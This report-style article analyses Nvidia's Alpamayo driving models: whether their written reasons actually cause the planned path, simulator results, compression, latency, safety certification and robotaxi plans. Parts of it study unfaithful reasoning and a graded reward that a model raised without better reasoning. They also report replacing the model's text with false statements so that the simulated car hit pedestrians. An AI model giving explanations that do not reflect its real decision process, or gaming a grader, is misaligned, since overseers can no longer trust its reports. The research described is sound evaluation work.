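In the turning tests by Gao and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 did much worse in two other simulators than in AlpaSim. Nvidia's own closed-loop scores all come from AlpaSim, so they may overstate how well the model would drive elsewhere. The other simulators may also be harder or less realistic. The gap alone doesn't show whether reasoning helps, because a path-only version of Alpamayo 1.5 might have lost just as much.

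### The public challenges

Nvidia opened two public challenges in 2026, and one of them, the *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), tests driving. Teams submit a driving model as a software package, and the organisers run it on private scenes. The larger track has scenes from nine countries, including Japan, Germany and the United States, and gives the models camera views all round the car. A smaller track uses scenes from nuPlan, an established dataset for testing driving models. The other challenge, described earlier, scores only written explanations.

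This is a stronger test than the 913 public scenes because teams can't train on its private scenes. Models that reason in text also compete directly with models that don't. The rankings still won't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the teams use different networks. In the larger track, they may also train on private data, so a team could win just because it has more recordings.

The organisers have corrected the scoring several times. At first, it recorded violations in some scenes even when the car followed the human driver's path exactly, and the nuPlan track didn't check whether cars left the road. On 22 October, the organisers fixed another fault that had wrongly failed cars for straying too far sideways, and re-evaluated the existing results. Nvidia published the Alpamayo scores in August. If the same faults affected the version of AlpaSim used for those scores, they need correcting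 too.

Scores also vary between runs of the same model, so the leading teams get extra runs at the end, one in the larger track and two in the nuPlan track. The organisers planned to choose the winners in the second half of November and present the results at NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each team could make three official submissions a month. A team could have used two of them to enter the same model with its reasoning on and then off, which would test the effect of the reasoning text more directly than ranking different models.

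## Are the stated reasons the real causes of what the car does?

Learning to write reasons may improve a model's driving even if those reasons don't cause its decisions. An explanation from Alpamayo can describe the scene accurately, match the planned path, and help cause that path, but any one of these can be true without the others. Nvidia's grades for the text and its consistency scores give evidence about whether the explanation is accurate and matches the path, but not about whether it helped cause the path.

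An explanation can be true and match the planned path without affecting it. In an invented example, a car is approaching a zebra crossing at 30 km/h. A pedestrian has stepped onto the crossing, and a van just ahead of the car is braking. The model writes "Slow down because a pedestrian is on the crossing" and plans a path that slows down. But the action expert is responding only to the van's brake lights and would have planned the same path without the text. The next day, there is a pedestrian but no van, and the car drives on without slowing even though the model writes the same sentence.

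An explanation can also name the right cause without having any effect itself. For example, if the explanation cites a pedestrian but the action expert responds to the pedestrian directly through the image tokens, removing the pedestrian would change the path, but removing the text would not. Researchers therefore need to change the text and the scene separately to find out whether the path depends on the explanation, the object it names, or both.

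### Nvidia's case and the objection to it

Nvidia argues that the stated reasons can influence the path because the model generates the path after the text and can draw on it, and because reinforcement learning rewards agreement between the two. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who both work at Nvidia, argue that such a model can "be interrogated, audited, and trusted in ways a black-box planner cannot".

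The stated reasons may not be the real causes, because the action expert reads the image and motion entries in the backbone's cache as well as the text, and nothing in the design forces it to use the text. When Kim and colleagues pruned the backbone to the parts that mattered most for writing, the model still wrote fluent explanations, but the paths it planned got worse.

Agreement between the text and the path doesn't show that the stated reasons caused the path, because both may come from the same images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, describes designs in which they do. The same problem arises with language models. According to *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a consistent chain of steps looks the same whether the model used the steps to reach its answer or produced them as an after-the-fact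 explanation. *RFEval* (2026) therefore counts reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent and also influences the answer.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Nvidia researchers including Marco Pavone, argues that agreement is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

### How often the text is true and fits the path

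In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 texts and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 driving in AlpaSim. They judged each text without looking at the path, and called it reliable if its claims about the scene were correct, its manoeuvre was safe and its logic was coherent. Fifty of the texts failed, and in 43 of them the model made a false or unsupported claim about the scene, such as placing a car from the next lane directly ahead.

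The texts were most reliable for simple driving, passing in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping but only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of yielding. Of the 100 reliable texts, 74 agreed with the path, so about half of the 150 outputs passed both checks. The rate is probably higher in everyday driving, because the researchers chose the scenes for variety. One person labelled most of the pairs alone.

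*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) found much worse agreement between text and path. For every scene in which the text clearly said the car would move left or right, the study checked which side of its starting line the path ended on. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched its text in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. The path from AutoVLA, another driving model, matched in 66 of 74.

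The measurement probably makes Alpamayo look worse than it is. Many of its sideways moves are small nudges within a lane, and a bend in the road can hide them. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that stays in its lane for 89 metres ends up about eight metres to the right of its original heading, so a half-metre nudge to the left would count as a contradiction. Yu and colleagues found this in one scene, where the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, but the car had moved 1.5 metres left relative to the lane, as its text stated.

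### Rewriting the reason

To test for cause, Manalu and colleagues kept the images and motion fixed, replaced the model's text and measured how far the path moved. Any change in wording can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. With *D* for the average distance between two paths, *o* for the images and motion, *r* for the original text, *r*′ for the edited text and *r*ₚ for the paraphrase:

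effect of the edit = *D*(τ from *o* and *r*′, τ from *o* and *r*) − *D*(τ from *o* and *rₚ*, τ from *o* and *r*)

The test used 349 real driving events, each run three times. The figures below are averages in metres. For comparison, the last row gives the change in the path when the cameras were blanked.

| Change | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Delete the text | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.027 | 0.098 |
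| Use a decision from another scene | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Negate the decision with a template | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Rewrite it with a different decision | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Blank the cameras | 3.24 | 3.28 |

The meaning of the text affects the path Alpamayo 1.5 plans. All three edits that change the stated decision move the path by about half a metre or more, while filler has little effect. Only one of the three edits strongly affects Alpamayo 1's path. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, although the two models also have different backbones.

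The researchers call the link weak because these edits move Alpamayo 1.5's path only 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras does. That comparison is hard to interpret because blanking the cameras removes the model's view of the road as well as the reason for its decision. Comparing the change in path with the change needed to follow the new text would be more informative. If the edit turns a half-metre nudge to the left into one to the right, following it fully would move the path by a little under a metre on average. If the edit tells a car at 10 m/s to stop instead of driving on, and it brakes at 2 m/s², the average change should be about 13.5 metres. So 0.64 metres would be close to the full change for nudges and almost none of it for stops, and an average over all the scenes can't distinguish these cases.

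Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning text changes the planned path no more than paraphrasing it does. The simplest explanation is that the text usually repeats a decision the action expert can also work out from the images, so the path stays the same without the text but can change if the text is false.

The older model seems to depend more on its text. Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran Alpamayo 1 on 1,996 scenes, first with its reasoning on and then with the text cut off after one token. The average error on clean images rose from 2.01 to 2.31 metres, and lane changes were affected most. This is some evidence that writing the text helps while the model is driving, as well as during training. But the model was always trained to plan after a full text, so part of the increase may come from the unfamiliar situation.

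### When false words cause a crash

The most striking evidence that the words affect what the car does comes from Uber's self-driving research group. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the text of three models in CARLA, a simulator with computer-drawn streets. It first reinserted each model's own text by the same method. This changed nothing, so the method itself wasn't disturbing the car's path.

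When Alpamayo 1.5 was given a text about a car ahead at every step on an empty road, it travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it did with its own text. A text about a pedestrian reduced the distance by 14.9 metres. The effects on single predictions were three to five times weaker in Alpamayo 1.

They then put real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted a false statement that the road was clear. With its own text, Alpamayo 1.5 had stopped every time. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect. The text seems to affect the driving most when the visual evidence is weak.

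ORION, an open driving model trained in CARLA, showed the opposite pattern. As it approached a stopped car, its text agreed with its driving 92% of the time, compared with 13% for Alpamayo 1.5, which had often slowed to a crawl early while its text still said to slow down. But the meaning of ORION's text had little effect on its driving. One of its braking texts shortened the path by 0.44 metres on average, the same words in random order shortened it by almost as much, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 metres. Agreement alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that ORION's stated reasons were more likely than Alpamayo's to be the real causes of its driving.

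Alpamayo trained on real video, so CARLA's artificial images probably weaken its vision and make it depend more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of their effects as an upper limit. The direction of the effects is more trustworthy, especially because the edits on real recordings also changed the path.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found no effect. They gave Alpamayo 1.5 five conflicting texts for a car accelerating through a green light, including an order to brake for a red one. The path did not respond to any of them, even with the images and motion masked. They conclude that the action expert never uses the reasoning. But they tested only one scene, and the two larger studies found clear effects in the same model. With the images and motion masked, the text was almost the only information left about the scene, so the complete lack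 of response could also mean that the replacement text never reached the action expert.

If the car's path closely follows the text, it also follows false text, and a third of the texts that Yu and colleagues examined were unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. An action expert that can use the images to override a bad sentence is safer, but its explanations are less dependable.

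### Changing the scene

If a stated reason is the real cause of what the car does, removing the object it names should change both the explanation and the car's path. In 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to erase that object, along with its shadows and reflections, from every camera view. The erased object never appeared in the model's new explanations, which is good evidence that they depend on what is in the images.

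The paths were less reassuring because they didn't always change with the text. In one scene, the original text described nudging right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it described nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed almost the same. The researchers found other paths that didn't follow the new text, but they don't report how often this happened. That rate would be the most useful number from the experiment, because it would show how often the named object really shaped the path.

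Foutter and colleagues instead used an image generator to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 German street scenes, and had Google's Gemini judge the responses. Alpamayo 1.5's text was appropriate to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%. In 4.6%, or about three scenes, both were appropriate and the path followed from the stated reason. If text and path were independent, both would be appropriate in about 2.6%, or between one and two scenes, so the test gives little sign that they are linked. In one scene, the text described yielding to a fallen cyclist, but the path steered without slowing down.

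These were generated images unlike anything in the model's training. The model scored low on text and path separately, which suggests that it often failed to recognise the hazard at all. The result is still worrying, because Nvidia expects reasoning to help most with rare hazards.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj made a milder change to the input by adding noise, fog, darkness or glare to Alpamayo 1's images. When the model's explanation changed, its path moved 5.3 times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. The reported deviations of 21.8 and 4.1 metres are square roots of the squared differences summed over all 64 points on the path. They correspond to about 2.7 and 0.5 metres at a typical point.

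This shows that text and path tend to fail together, which is useful for detecting problems. It doesn't show that one causes the other, as the researchers point out, because bad images can disturb both. Some of the gap may also have a technical cause. If the software draws the words and the path's starting noise from one random sequence, changing the length of the text also changes the noise.

### Does the model use its cameras at all?

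A stated reason such as "the light is red" can't be the real cause if the model is driving mainly from its own recent motion. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in the 3-billion-parameter version of Impromptu-VLA, but not in Alpamayo. Impromptu-VLA receives a single front image and three seconds of the car's history.

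Removing the image raised the open-loop error from 0.311 to 0.333 metres, or 7.1%, and lowered the safety score in closed-loop drives through dangerous scenarios by 14.6%. The open-loop test alone may therefore understate how much the model relies on the image. Heavily blurring the image lowered the safety score by up to 31.5%, more than twice as much as removing it, so a misleading picture may be worse for this model than none.

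The model was already poor at these scenarios, crashing in 76.6% of them with clear images and 79.3% without images. Its performance had little room to get worse, so the closed-loop results may understate how much a better driver would depend on vision. The open-loop result matters more for Alpamayo, because it shows that a model can score well on recorded drives while hardly using the images its explanations would describe.

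Alpamayo clearly uses its cameras. Blanking them moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 3.28 metres on average and by 9.26 metres at its end. These figures measure how far the path moved, not how much its error increased, so they can't be compared directly with those for Impromptu-VLA. They also don't show which things in the images matter.

### What the explanations are good for

Engineers can use the model's stated reasons to look for faults even if those reasons had no effect on the car. If a car ran a red light after the model wrote that the light was green, they can correct the sentence and rerun the recorded moment with the same random noise. If the model now plans to stop, the written mistake affected the car's path. If it still plans to drive on, they need to look at how the action expert uses the images. The text gives engineers a hypothesis they can test within minutes, which a plain end-to-end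 network does not.

A mismatch between text and path is also a useful warning that the path may be unsafe. When the text was reliable, Yu and colleagues found that 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 matching paths (3%). Their best automatic check, in which Claude Opus 5.5 compared the text with the path's position in its lane, flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. The check needs a high-definition map to work out the position in the lane, which Alpamayo does not use.

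A mismatch between the text and the path can warn of danger even without proof that the stated reason caused the path, if mismatches and danger tend to occur together. But a match is weak evidence that a path is safe. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, five matched their texts. The wording isn't a reliable sign of doubt either, since Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo 1 wrote phrases such as "the lane ahead is clear" just as confidently with corrupted images as with clean ones.

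A company that wants to prove its car is safe needs more than correct explanations. Even if the model is always right that there are pedestrians to brake for, that doesn't show that they cause the braking, as the zebra crossing example illustrates. Tests that remove the pedestrian or the van would be much stronger evidence, and so would the car's braking record. Chembu and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt the model's grasp of causes. Alpamayo 1.5 correctly answered 36.9% of their questions about what was affecting the car, compared with 70.6% for Cosmos-Reason2, the general model its backbone comes from, and 45.8% for random guessing. They counted as wrong any answers their software couldn't interpret, so part of the drop may be due to formatting.

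Accident investigators should treat the text as a record of what the model wrote, which may not be why the car moved as it did. In the 2018 Tempe crash, the changing object labels helped to explain the failure because the software had acted on them, but Alpamayo's action expert may not have used the text. To find out, investigators would need to replay the moment with the text or the scene changed, using the original images, the car's motion, the exact weights and the random noise. Alpamayo 2 Edge writes reasons only when the situation seems to call for them, so there may be no text to examine.

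When the car brakes, a true sentence that fits its motion may be enough to reassure passengers, even if it doesn't give the real cause. But using the word "because" overstates the evidence and could lead them to trust the car in situations it can't handle. A display reading "Slowing down. Pedestrian ahead." would give them the same useful information without claiming that the car slowed because of the pedestrian.

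## Can it run in a car, and what keeps it safe there?

As released, Nvidia's three large Alpamayo models need too much memory or time to run in a production car. In its August fact sheet, Nvidia expects developers to use them in the cloud as teachers to train smaller models, then compress those smaller models to run on DRIVE AGX Thor, its in-car computer. Nvidia expected the first production vehicles with such models in late 2026 or early 2027.

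Alpamayo 2 Super is too big for Thor's memory. In Nvidia's test with seven cameras, the model used up to 72,115 MiB. That is about 10% more than Thor's 64 GB (65,536 MiB), which must also hold other software. Using fewer cameras would hardly help, because the model's 34 billion parameters, at two bytes each, already take up about 64,800 MiB.

The 10-billion-parameter models would fit. Kim and colleagues measured a peak of 22.5 GiB for Alpamayo 1.5. The difficulty with these models is speed.

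### Training a student on the teacher's output

In distillation, as Nvidia describes it, the teacher model generates reasoning texts and trajectories in the data centre, and the student model learns from them. The teacher can take minutes over each clip because it isn't driving a car in real time. Nvidia suggests two ways to train the student, output supervision and feature supervision.

With output supervision, the student learns to reproduce what the teacher puts out. For text, a common version uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token *k*:

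loss = −(sum over *k* of *p*(teacher, *k*) × log *p*(student, *k*))

If the road is clear on both sides of an obstacle, the teacher might follow "Nudge to the" with a 70% probability for "left" and 30% for "right". A written label contains only one of these words, so it trains the student as if the other were wrong. Training the student on the probabilities teaches it that passing on the right was also reasonable.

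With feature supervision, the student also imitates numbers inside the teacher. If *h* is the list of numbers that a network computes for one part of the scene, the loss is

loss = ‖*W* *h*(student) − *h*(teacher)‖²

where *W* is a learned conversion, needed because the student's lists are shorter. This can pass on details that never reach the teacher's text, such as which way a pedestrian is facing.

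Alpamayo 2 Edge is Nvidia's own example of a student model. According to the Chinese technology site Leiphone's *英伟达博客发声：她不一样，她懂显卡 ( bushi )，她懂端到端！*, Nvidia trained it on reasoning labels generated by Alpamayo 2 Super. The article warns that such labels can pass the teacher model's biases on to the student.

To limit this, Nvidia scores reasoning texts with AlpaJudge, the model that also grades its public reasoning challenge. In an experiment with Alpamayo 2 Super that Leiphone describes, training with an ordinary reward raised the automatic score by 13.4% but human ratings by only 1.8%. Training with AlpaJudge as the reward raised the automatic score by 10.2% and human ratings by 11.4%. This supports the earlier suspicion that a model can learn to raise its score without reasoning much better, and suggests that calibrating the grader against human judgments helps.

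### Storing each number in fewer bits

Quantisation leaves the network's structure alone and stores its numbers less precisely. In a simple 4-bit scheme, a group of weights shares one scale *s*, and each weight becomes a whole number *q* from −8 to 7:

weight ≈ *s* × *q*

If *s* is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as *q* = 2, which stands for 0.2 and takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit number. But if the same group contains a weight of 5.6, the scale has to rise to 0.8, and 0.234 rounds to zero. Practical methods therefore use small groups and choose the scales carefully.

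*FlashDrive* applies 4-bit weights to the backbone of Alpamayo 1.5 and leaves the action expert at 16 bits, because rounding errors affect a continuous path more. This cut memory use from 31.6 to 18.3 GB when the model generated six trajectories.

By the same arithmetic, 4-bit weights would shrink Alpamayo 2 Super to about 17 GB, which would fit on Thor, but the model would still be far too slow. To write each token, the computer has to read nearly all of the backbone's weights from memory. Assuming Thor reads about 270 GB a second, 16 GB of backbone weights would take 59 ms per token. A 40-token reason would then take 2.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. Compression therefore can't replace distillation for the largest model.

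### Where the 99 milliseconds go

Nvidia has often quoted a response time of 99 ms for the first Alpamayo model. *Alpamayo-R1* breaks it down as follows, and the last two columns of the table convert each time into the distance the car travels.

| Stage | Time | At 50 km/h | At 120 km/h |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Encode the images | 3.4 ms | 0.05 m | 0.1 m |
| Prefill (run the input through the backbone) | 16.5 ms | 0.2 m | 0.6 m |
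| Write 40 reasoning tokens | 70 ms | 1.0 m | 2.3 m |
| Produce the trajectory in five steps | 8.8 ms | 0.1 m | 0.3 m |
| Total | 99 ms | 1.4 m | 3.3 m |

Without the reasoning text, the total time is 29 ms. If the backbone also wrote the trajectory, as 127 tokens, the total would be 312 ms, which is a strong practical reason to use the separate action expert.

An extra metre of travel in town is a small drawback if the text improves the plan. The car keeps following its previous trajectory while it waits, so the delay matters mainly when something new happens. If a child steps out just after the model has received its images, the child first appears in the next run. If the runs happen one after another, the new path can take almost 200 ms to arrive. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 2.8 metres in that time, before the brakes respond.

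The real delay is probably a little longer than Nvidia's total. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) divides the released software into preprocessing, reasoning, action generation and postprocessing. The four stages in Nvidia's table add up to 98.7 ms, which leaves almost none of the total for preparing the images or converting the output.

### Which model was that fast?

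Nvidia measured the 99 ms on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card, and doesn't give the model's size alongside the timing. The card's memory speed allows an estimate, which is not Nvidia's own. The card can read about 1.8 TB a second. The 8.2-billion-parameter backbone of Alpamayo 1.5 takes up 16.4 GB at 16 bits, so writing one token at a time would take at least

16.4 GB ÷ 1,800 GB/s ≈ 9.1 ms per token

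or 364 ms for 40 tokens. Nvidia's 70 ms leaves only 1.75 ms per token, enough to read about 1.6 billion 16-bit parameters. A 10-billion-parameter model could not have written the text this way. The 0.5-billion-parameter model that Nvidia used for many of the paper's experiments could have.

Measurements of the released model support the same conclusion. *FlashDrive* reports that Alpamayo 1.5 takes 717 ms on an RTX PRO 6000. A car at 50 km/h travels 10 metres in that time. Writing only about 16 tokens took 272 ms, and the action expert took 114 ms. That leaves about 331 ms for encoding the images and prefilling, compared with 20 ms in Nvidia's test. Better software or fewer images could explain some of the gap, but the simplest explanation is that Nvidia tested a smaller model. The 99 ms is therefore probably not the speed of the model that developers can download.

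### Getting the larger model down to 151 milliseconds

*FlashDrive* cuts the 717 ms to 151 ms on the same card by removing repeated work. Three of the four frames from each camera were already in the previous run, so the software processes only the new one and reuses the stored keys and values for the rest. This made encoding and prefilling more than three times as fast. But the stored values no longer exactly match those from a full run, which added about 0.3 metres to the error of a single predicted path. This affected the text less than the path, and retraining only the action expert recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

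For the text, a small draft network guesses eight tokens at once. The backbone checks the whole block in one pass and keeps the guesses that match its own predictions, 5.6 on average. Driving explanations suit this method because they are short and repetitive. Together with general software improvements, it cut the time needed to write the text to 58 ms. The action expert saves time by computing only four of its eight steps afresh, since the direction of change hardly varies in the middle steps.

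With all the changes, the best of six paths was about 0.08 metres less accurate and a single path was 0.13 metres more accurate. This is a good result for a model of this size, but it doesn't show that the model would run this fast on Thor, because a workstation card has much faster memory than a car's computer.

### How much of the model can go?

Another approach is pruning, which removes parts of a trained network. In November 2026, Kim and colleagues used the two importance rankings described earlier to prune Alpamayo 1.5's backbone, keeping any part that ranked high for either the text or the path. They did not retrain the pruned model. The scene score measures progress along the route in AlpaSim, with penalties for leaving the road and for at-fault collisions.

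| Parameters removed | Open-loop error | LingoQA | Scene score, 150 scenes | Scene score, 100 hard scenes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.842 m | 73.2 | 0.750 | 0.510 |
| 24%, all from the backbone | 0.950 m | 68.8 | 0.828 | 0.595 |
| 39.4%, including the action expert | 0.951 m | | 0.793 | 0.600 |
| 30%, all from the backbone | 1.237 m | 47.4 | 0.866 | 0.651 |

The backbone still performs fairly well after a 24% cut. The path error rises by 13%, and the 4.4-point drop on LingoQA, a test of questions about driving scenes, could be due to chance. At 30%, the path error is 47% higher, and the answers score little better than always answering "yes", which would score 37.6. The 39.4% version has the same backbone as the 24% version, so most of its extra cuts cause no visible loss in performance.

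The choice of what to remove matters as much as the amount. At the 24% level, keeping only what mattered for the text nearly doubled the path error, to 1.584 metres. Keeping only what mattered for the path held the error to 1.008 metres but lowered the LingoQA score to 37.0. Removing 93.75% of the action expert's internal channels at random raised the path error to 3.466 metres.

The scene scores are puzzling because they rise as the open-loop error grows. Removing half of each backbone layer is unlikely to improve the model's driving. Pruning may have a side effect that raises the simulator score, such as a change in speed, and the test may have too few scenes to rank the versions reliably.

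At 24%, a rival pruning method left a model that scored 34.2 on LingoQA, worse than always answering "yes". Yet it drove slightly better than the original on both sets of scenes. The model could apparently still drive in AlpaSim after losing most of its ability to answer questions about what it saw. A company that tests only a compressed model's driving could therefore ship one whose explanations are useless.

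Pruning alone doesn't make the model fast enough. In the tested setup, the smallest pruned version took 978 ms per plan, down from 1,342 ms, and used 14.3 GiB of memory, down from 22.5 GiB.

### The version made for Thor

Nvidia described an Alpamayo 1 workflow for Thor before it released the Edge model. Nvidia's *Build Next-Gen Physical AI with Edge‑First LLMs for Autonomous Vehicles and Robotics* presents TensorRT Edge-LLM, its software for running language models on in-car computers, and promises a recipe for distilling Alpamayo 1. It claims "production-viable latencies" on Thor but gives no figures.

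Alpamayo 2 Edge has a backbone of 2.45 billion parameters and an action expert of 0.2 billion, together less than a tenth the size of Alpamayo 2 Super. According to the AI-generated summary of Nvidia's November article, it takes 160 to 190 ms to get from camera image to trajectory on Thor, using a draft network like the one in *FlashDrive*. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.2 to 2.6 metres in that time. This is slower than the 100 ms that *Alpamayo-R1* gives as a typical real-time requirement, but unlike the 99 ms figure, it is for the computer that would be in the car.

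The small model also uses older camera frames than the earlier ones did. Leiphone reports that it takes 22 frames from six cameras. The two front cameras each supply frames from now and from 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds ago. At the all-way stop described earlier, these frames could show that the black SUV was already waiting two seconds before. A road worker's half-second wave could still fall between frames.

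When the model skips its reasoning in routine driving, it outputs a special marker instead. It still processes the images and plans a path, so it saves only the time it would take to write the reasoning. According to Leiphone, the published design has no separate detector for risky scenes, so the model itself has to identify when reasoning is needed. If it misclassifies an unusual scene as routine, it skips the reasoning where Nvidia expects it to help most. Even when it identifies a complicated scene correctly, writing out the reasoning delays the path at a moment when a quick response may matter.

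After distillation, Nvidia trained the model in AlpaGym and reports 48.9% better closed-loop driving than the best version without that stage.

### A road test with no distance

Nvidia has also tested the first model on real streets. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that a test vehicle handled complex urban scenarios "without human intervention". In one illustrated example, the car slows for a red light, waits, and turns when the light goes green, and the model's text explanation matches what the car does. The researchers conclude that the improvements in simulation carried over to the road.

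The account of the test omits the distance driven, the number of trips, the streets and the weather. It also doesn't explain how the researchers chose the drives, or whether a person had to take over in any others. The strength of the evidence depends on these details. Even 100 kilometres without an intervention would be compatible with a true rate of one every 33 kilometres, at the usual 95% confidence level. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 430,000 kilometres, so a short drive provides almost no evidence about safety at that level.

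The paper's abstract presents the 99 ms figure as confirmed by the road tests, but the detailed section gives it as a benchmark on the workstation card and doesn't specify which computer was in the car. The road tests do show that the model can control a real vehicle through ordinary junctions.

### What the safety certificate covers

Nvidia groups its safety work under the name Halos. Its *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2026) describes Halos as a system of hardware, software, tools and models that covers both development in the data centre and the computer in the car. The August fact sheet lists Alpamayo models among those that Halos supports, though Alpamayo isn't part of Halos.

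The certificate in that fact sheet is for DriveOS, the operating system on Nvidia's in-car computers. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, issued it, and Nvidia gives its level as ASIL D under ISO 26262. This standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics or software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it. ASIL D is the strictest of the four resulting levels.

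A certified operating system protects the driving model from only some failures. It can make sure that the planning program gets its computing time and that a crash in the music player doesn't corrupt the program's memory. But if Alpamayo mistakes a worker's stop signal for a wave, no failure of this kind has occurred, and DriveOS will still deliver the wrong trajectory on time.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, comes closer to that problem. It covers matters such as whether the training data represent the conditions the car will meet. Nvidia is more careful here, saying only that Alpamayo's reasoning texts can support a company's work on these requirements. It does not claim that anyone has certified the model.

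### A second system beside the model

Nvidia's Ali Kani describes a conventional safety system that runs alongside the learned driver. It could catch some of the model's mistakes. Such systems typically keep their own list of objects, reject any trajectory that would hit one, and substitute a safer path or a stop.

How much the checker helps depends on whether it fails at the same time as the model. Suppose the model plans a dangerous path once every 10,000 kilometres and the checker misses one in 100 of them. If the failures are independent, one dangerous path gets through every million kilometres. If the rain and darkness that cause the model's errors also make the checker miss one in five, one gets through every 50,000 kilometres. Lidar or radar can help because they have different weaknesses from the cameras Alpamayo uses.

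Guardrails can also block a correct decision, such as driving through a red light when a road worker waves the car on. Anyone assessing such a car would need to know how often the second system overrides the model, and in how many of those cases the model was right.

The Alpamayo Stack is complete driving software, so it has to include more than a network that proposes paths. Nvidia makes different safety claims for the stack, the open models and the software around them.

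| Component | Role | Nvidia's safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Open Alpamayo models | Plan paths and write reasons, mostly as teachers in the data centre | Reasoning text can support work on ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Alpamayo Stack | Complete driving software for the vehicle | Conventional guardrails beside the learned driver |
| Halos | Safety system from the data centre to the car | Supports Alpamayo models |
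| DriveOS | Operating system beneath the driving software | Certified, ISO 26262 ASIL D |

Carmakers can replace parts of the stack with their own code, so two cars using Alpamayo may have different student models, checks and fixed rules. The DriveOS certificate applies to both, but each company still has to show that its own combination drives safely.

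## Which robotaxi plans, including Uber's, depend on it?

Two large robotaxi plans, Uber's for 28 cities and its rival Bolt's for a European fleet, depend on Nvidia's own driving software. Neither service was carrying passengers in early December 2026. Many other robotaxi companies use Nvidia's computers with different driving software, so they could continue if Nvidia dropped Alpamayo.

### Hardware, driving software and development tools

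Hyperion is Nvidia's design for a car's computers and sensors. The current version has two Thor computers, 14 cameras, nine radars, three lidars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, according to Nvidia's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*. To drive a car, Hyperion needs separate driving software, which may be the Alpamayo Stack, another supplier's product or the carmaker's own code.

A company can also use the open Alpamayo models without putting them in a vehicle. Einride, a Swedish freight company, is building the next version of its own truck-driving software on Hyperion. Potter reports that Einride uses Alpamayo for training and validation, which happen before a truck goes on the road.

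Nvidia often groups these uses together in its publicity. In the same article, it claims that every major robotaxi programme at commercial scale uses its technology for training, simulation or in-car computing. Its list includes Tesla, which trains its driving networks on Nvidia supercomputers. The claim could therefore be true even if no robotaxi used Alpamayo.

In its August fact sheet, Nvidia warns against presenting Hyperion partners as Alpamayo customers, and gives Foxconn and VinFast as examples. VinFast, a Vietnamese carmaker, plans to use driving software from Autobrains (Davison, 2026, *Nvidia Drive Hyperion aims to power a robotaxi-ready world*). Uber is working with Autobrains in Munich on the same combination of Nvidia hardware and Autobrains software.

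### What Uber and Nvidia announced in March

On 16 March 2026, the two companies announced a fleet that would run entirely on Nvidia's driving software. It would start in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027 and reach 28 cities in North America, Europe, Australia and Asia by 2028. Uber and Nvidia's *NVIDIA to Launch L4 Software-Driven Robotaxis on Uber Across 28 Cities* sets out three stages for each city:

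1. Data-collection cars record local driving, which Nvidia uses for training.
2. The service opens with human operators.
3. The cars drive without an operator, at Level 4.

"Operator-led" presumably means that someone in the car is ready to take over, so the early 2027 launches could happen on time without any driverless rides. The first stage also shows that a model without a detailed map still needs work in each new city.

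The companies described Alpamayo's role in two ways that day. In the joint announcement, they described Alpamayo and Hyperion as central to the plan and said the data-collection cars help train "the Alpamayo engine", which suggests that an Alpamayo network would run in the car. In its own press release, Nvidia said the fleet would run on DRIVE AV, its complete driving software, and "tap into" the open Alpamayo models to speed up development and deployment. That could describe a fleet that uses Alpamayo only in the data centre.

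Most likely, a small network distilled from a large Alpamayo model drives the car as one part of Nvidia's complete software. The software Nvidia called "Alpamayo Stack" in October is probably much the same as what it called DRIVE AV in March.

Neither announcement gives the number of cars, their model or the names of the other 26 cities. Nvidia's release also has the usual legal warning that the company may offer products only "on a when-and-if-available basis". The best candidate for the car is the new Mercedes-Benz S-Class. *Physical AI Takes the Wheel* describes an Nvidia project with Mercedes and Uber to develop robotaxis based on the S-Class, using Hyperion, Nvidia's Level 4 software and the open Alpamayo models.

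### The plan in December 2026

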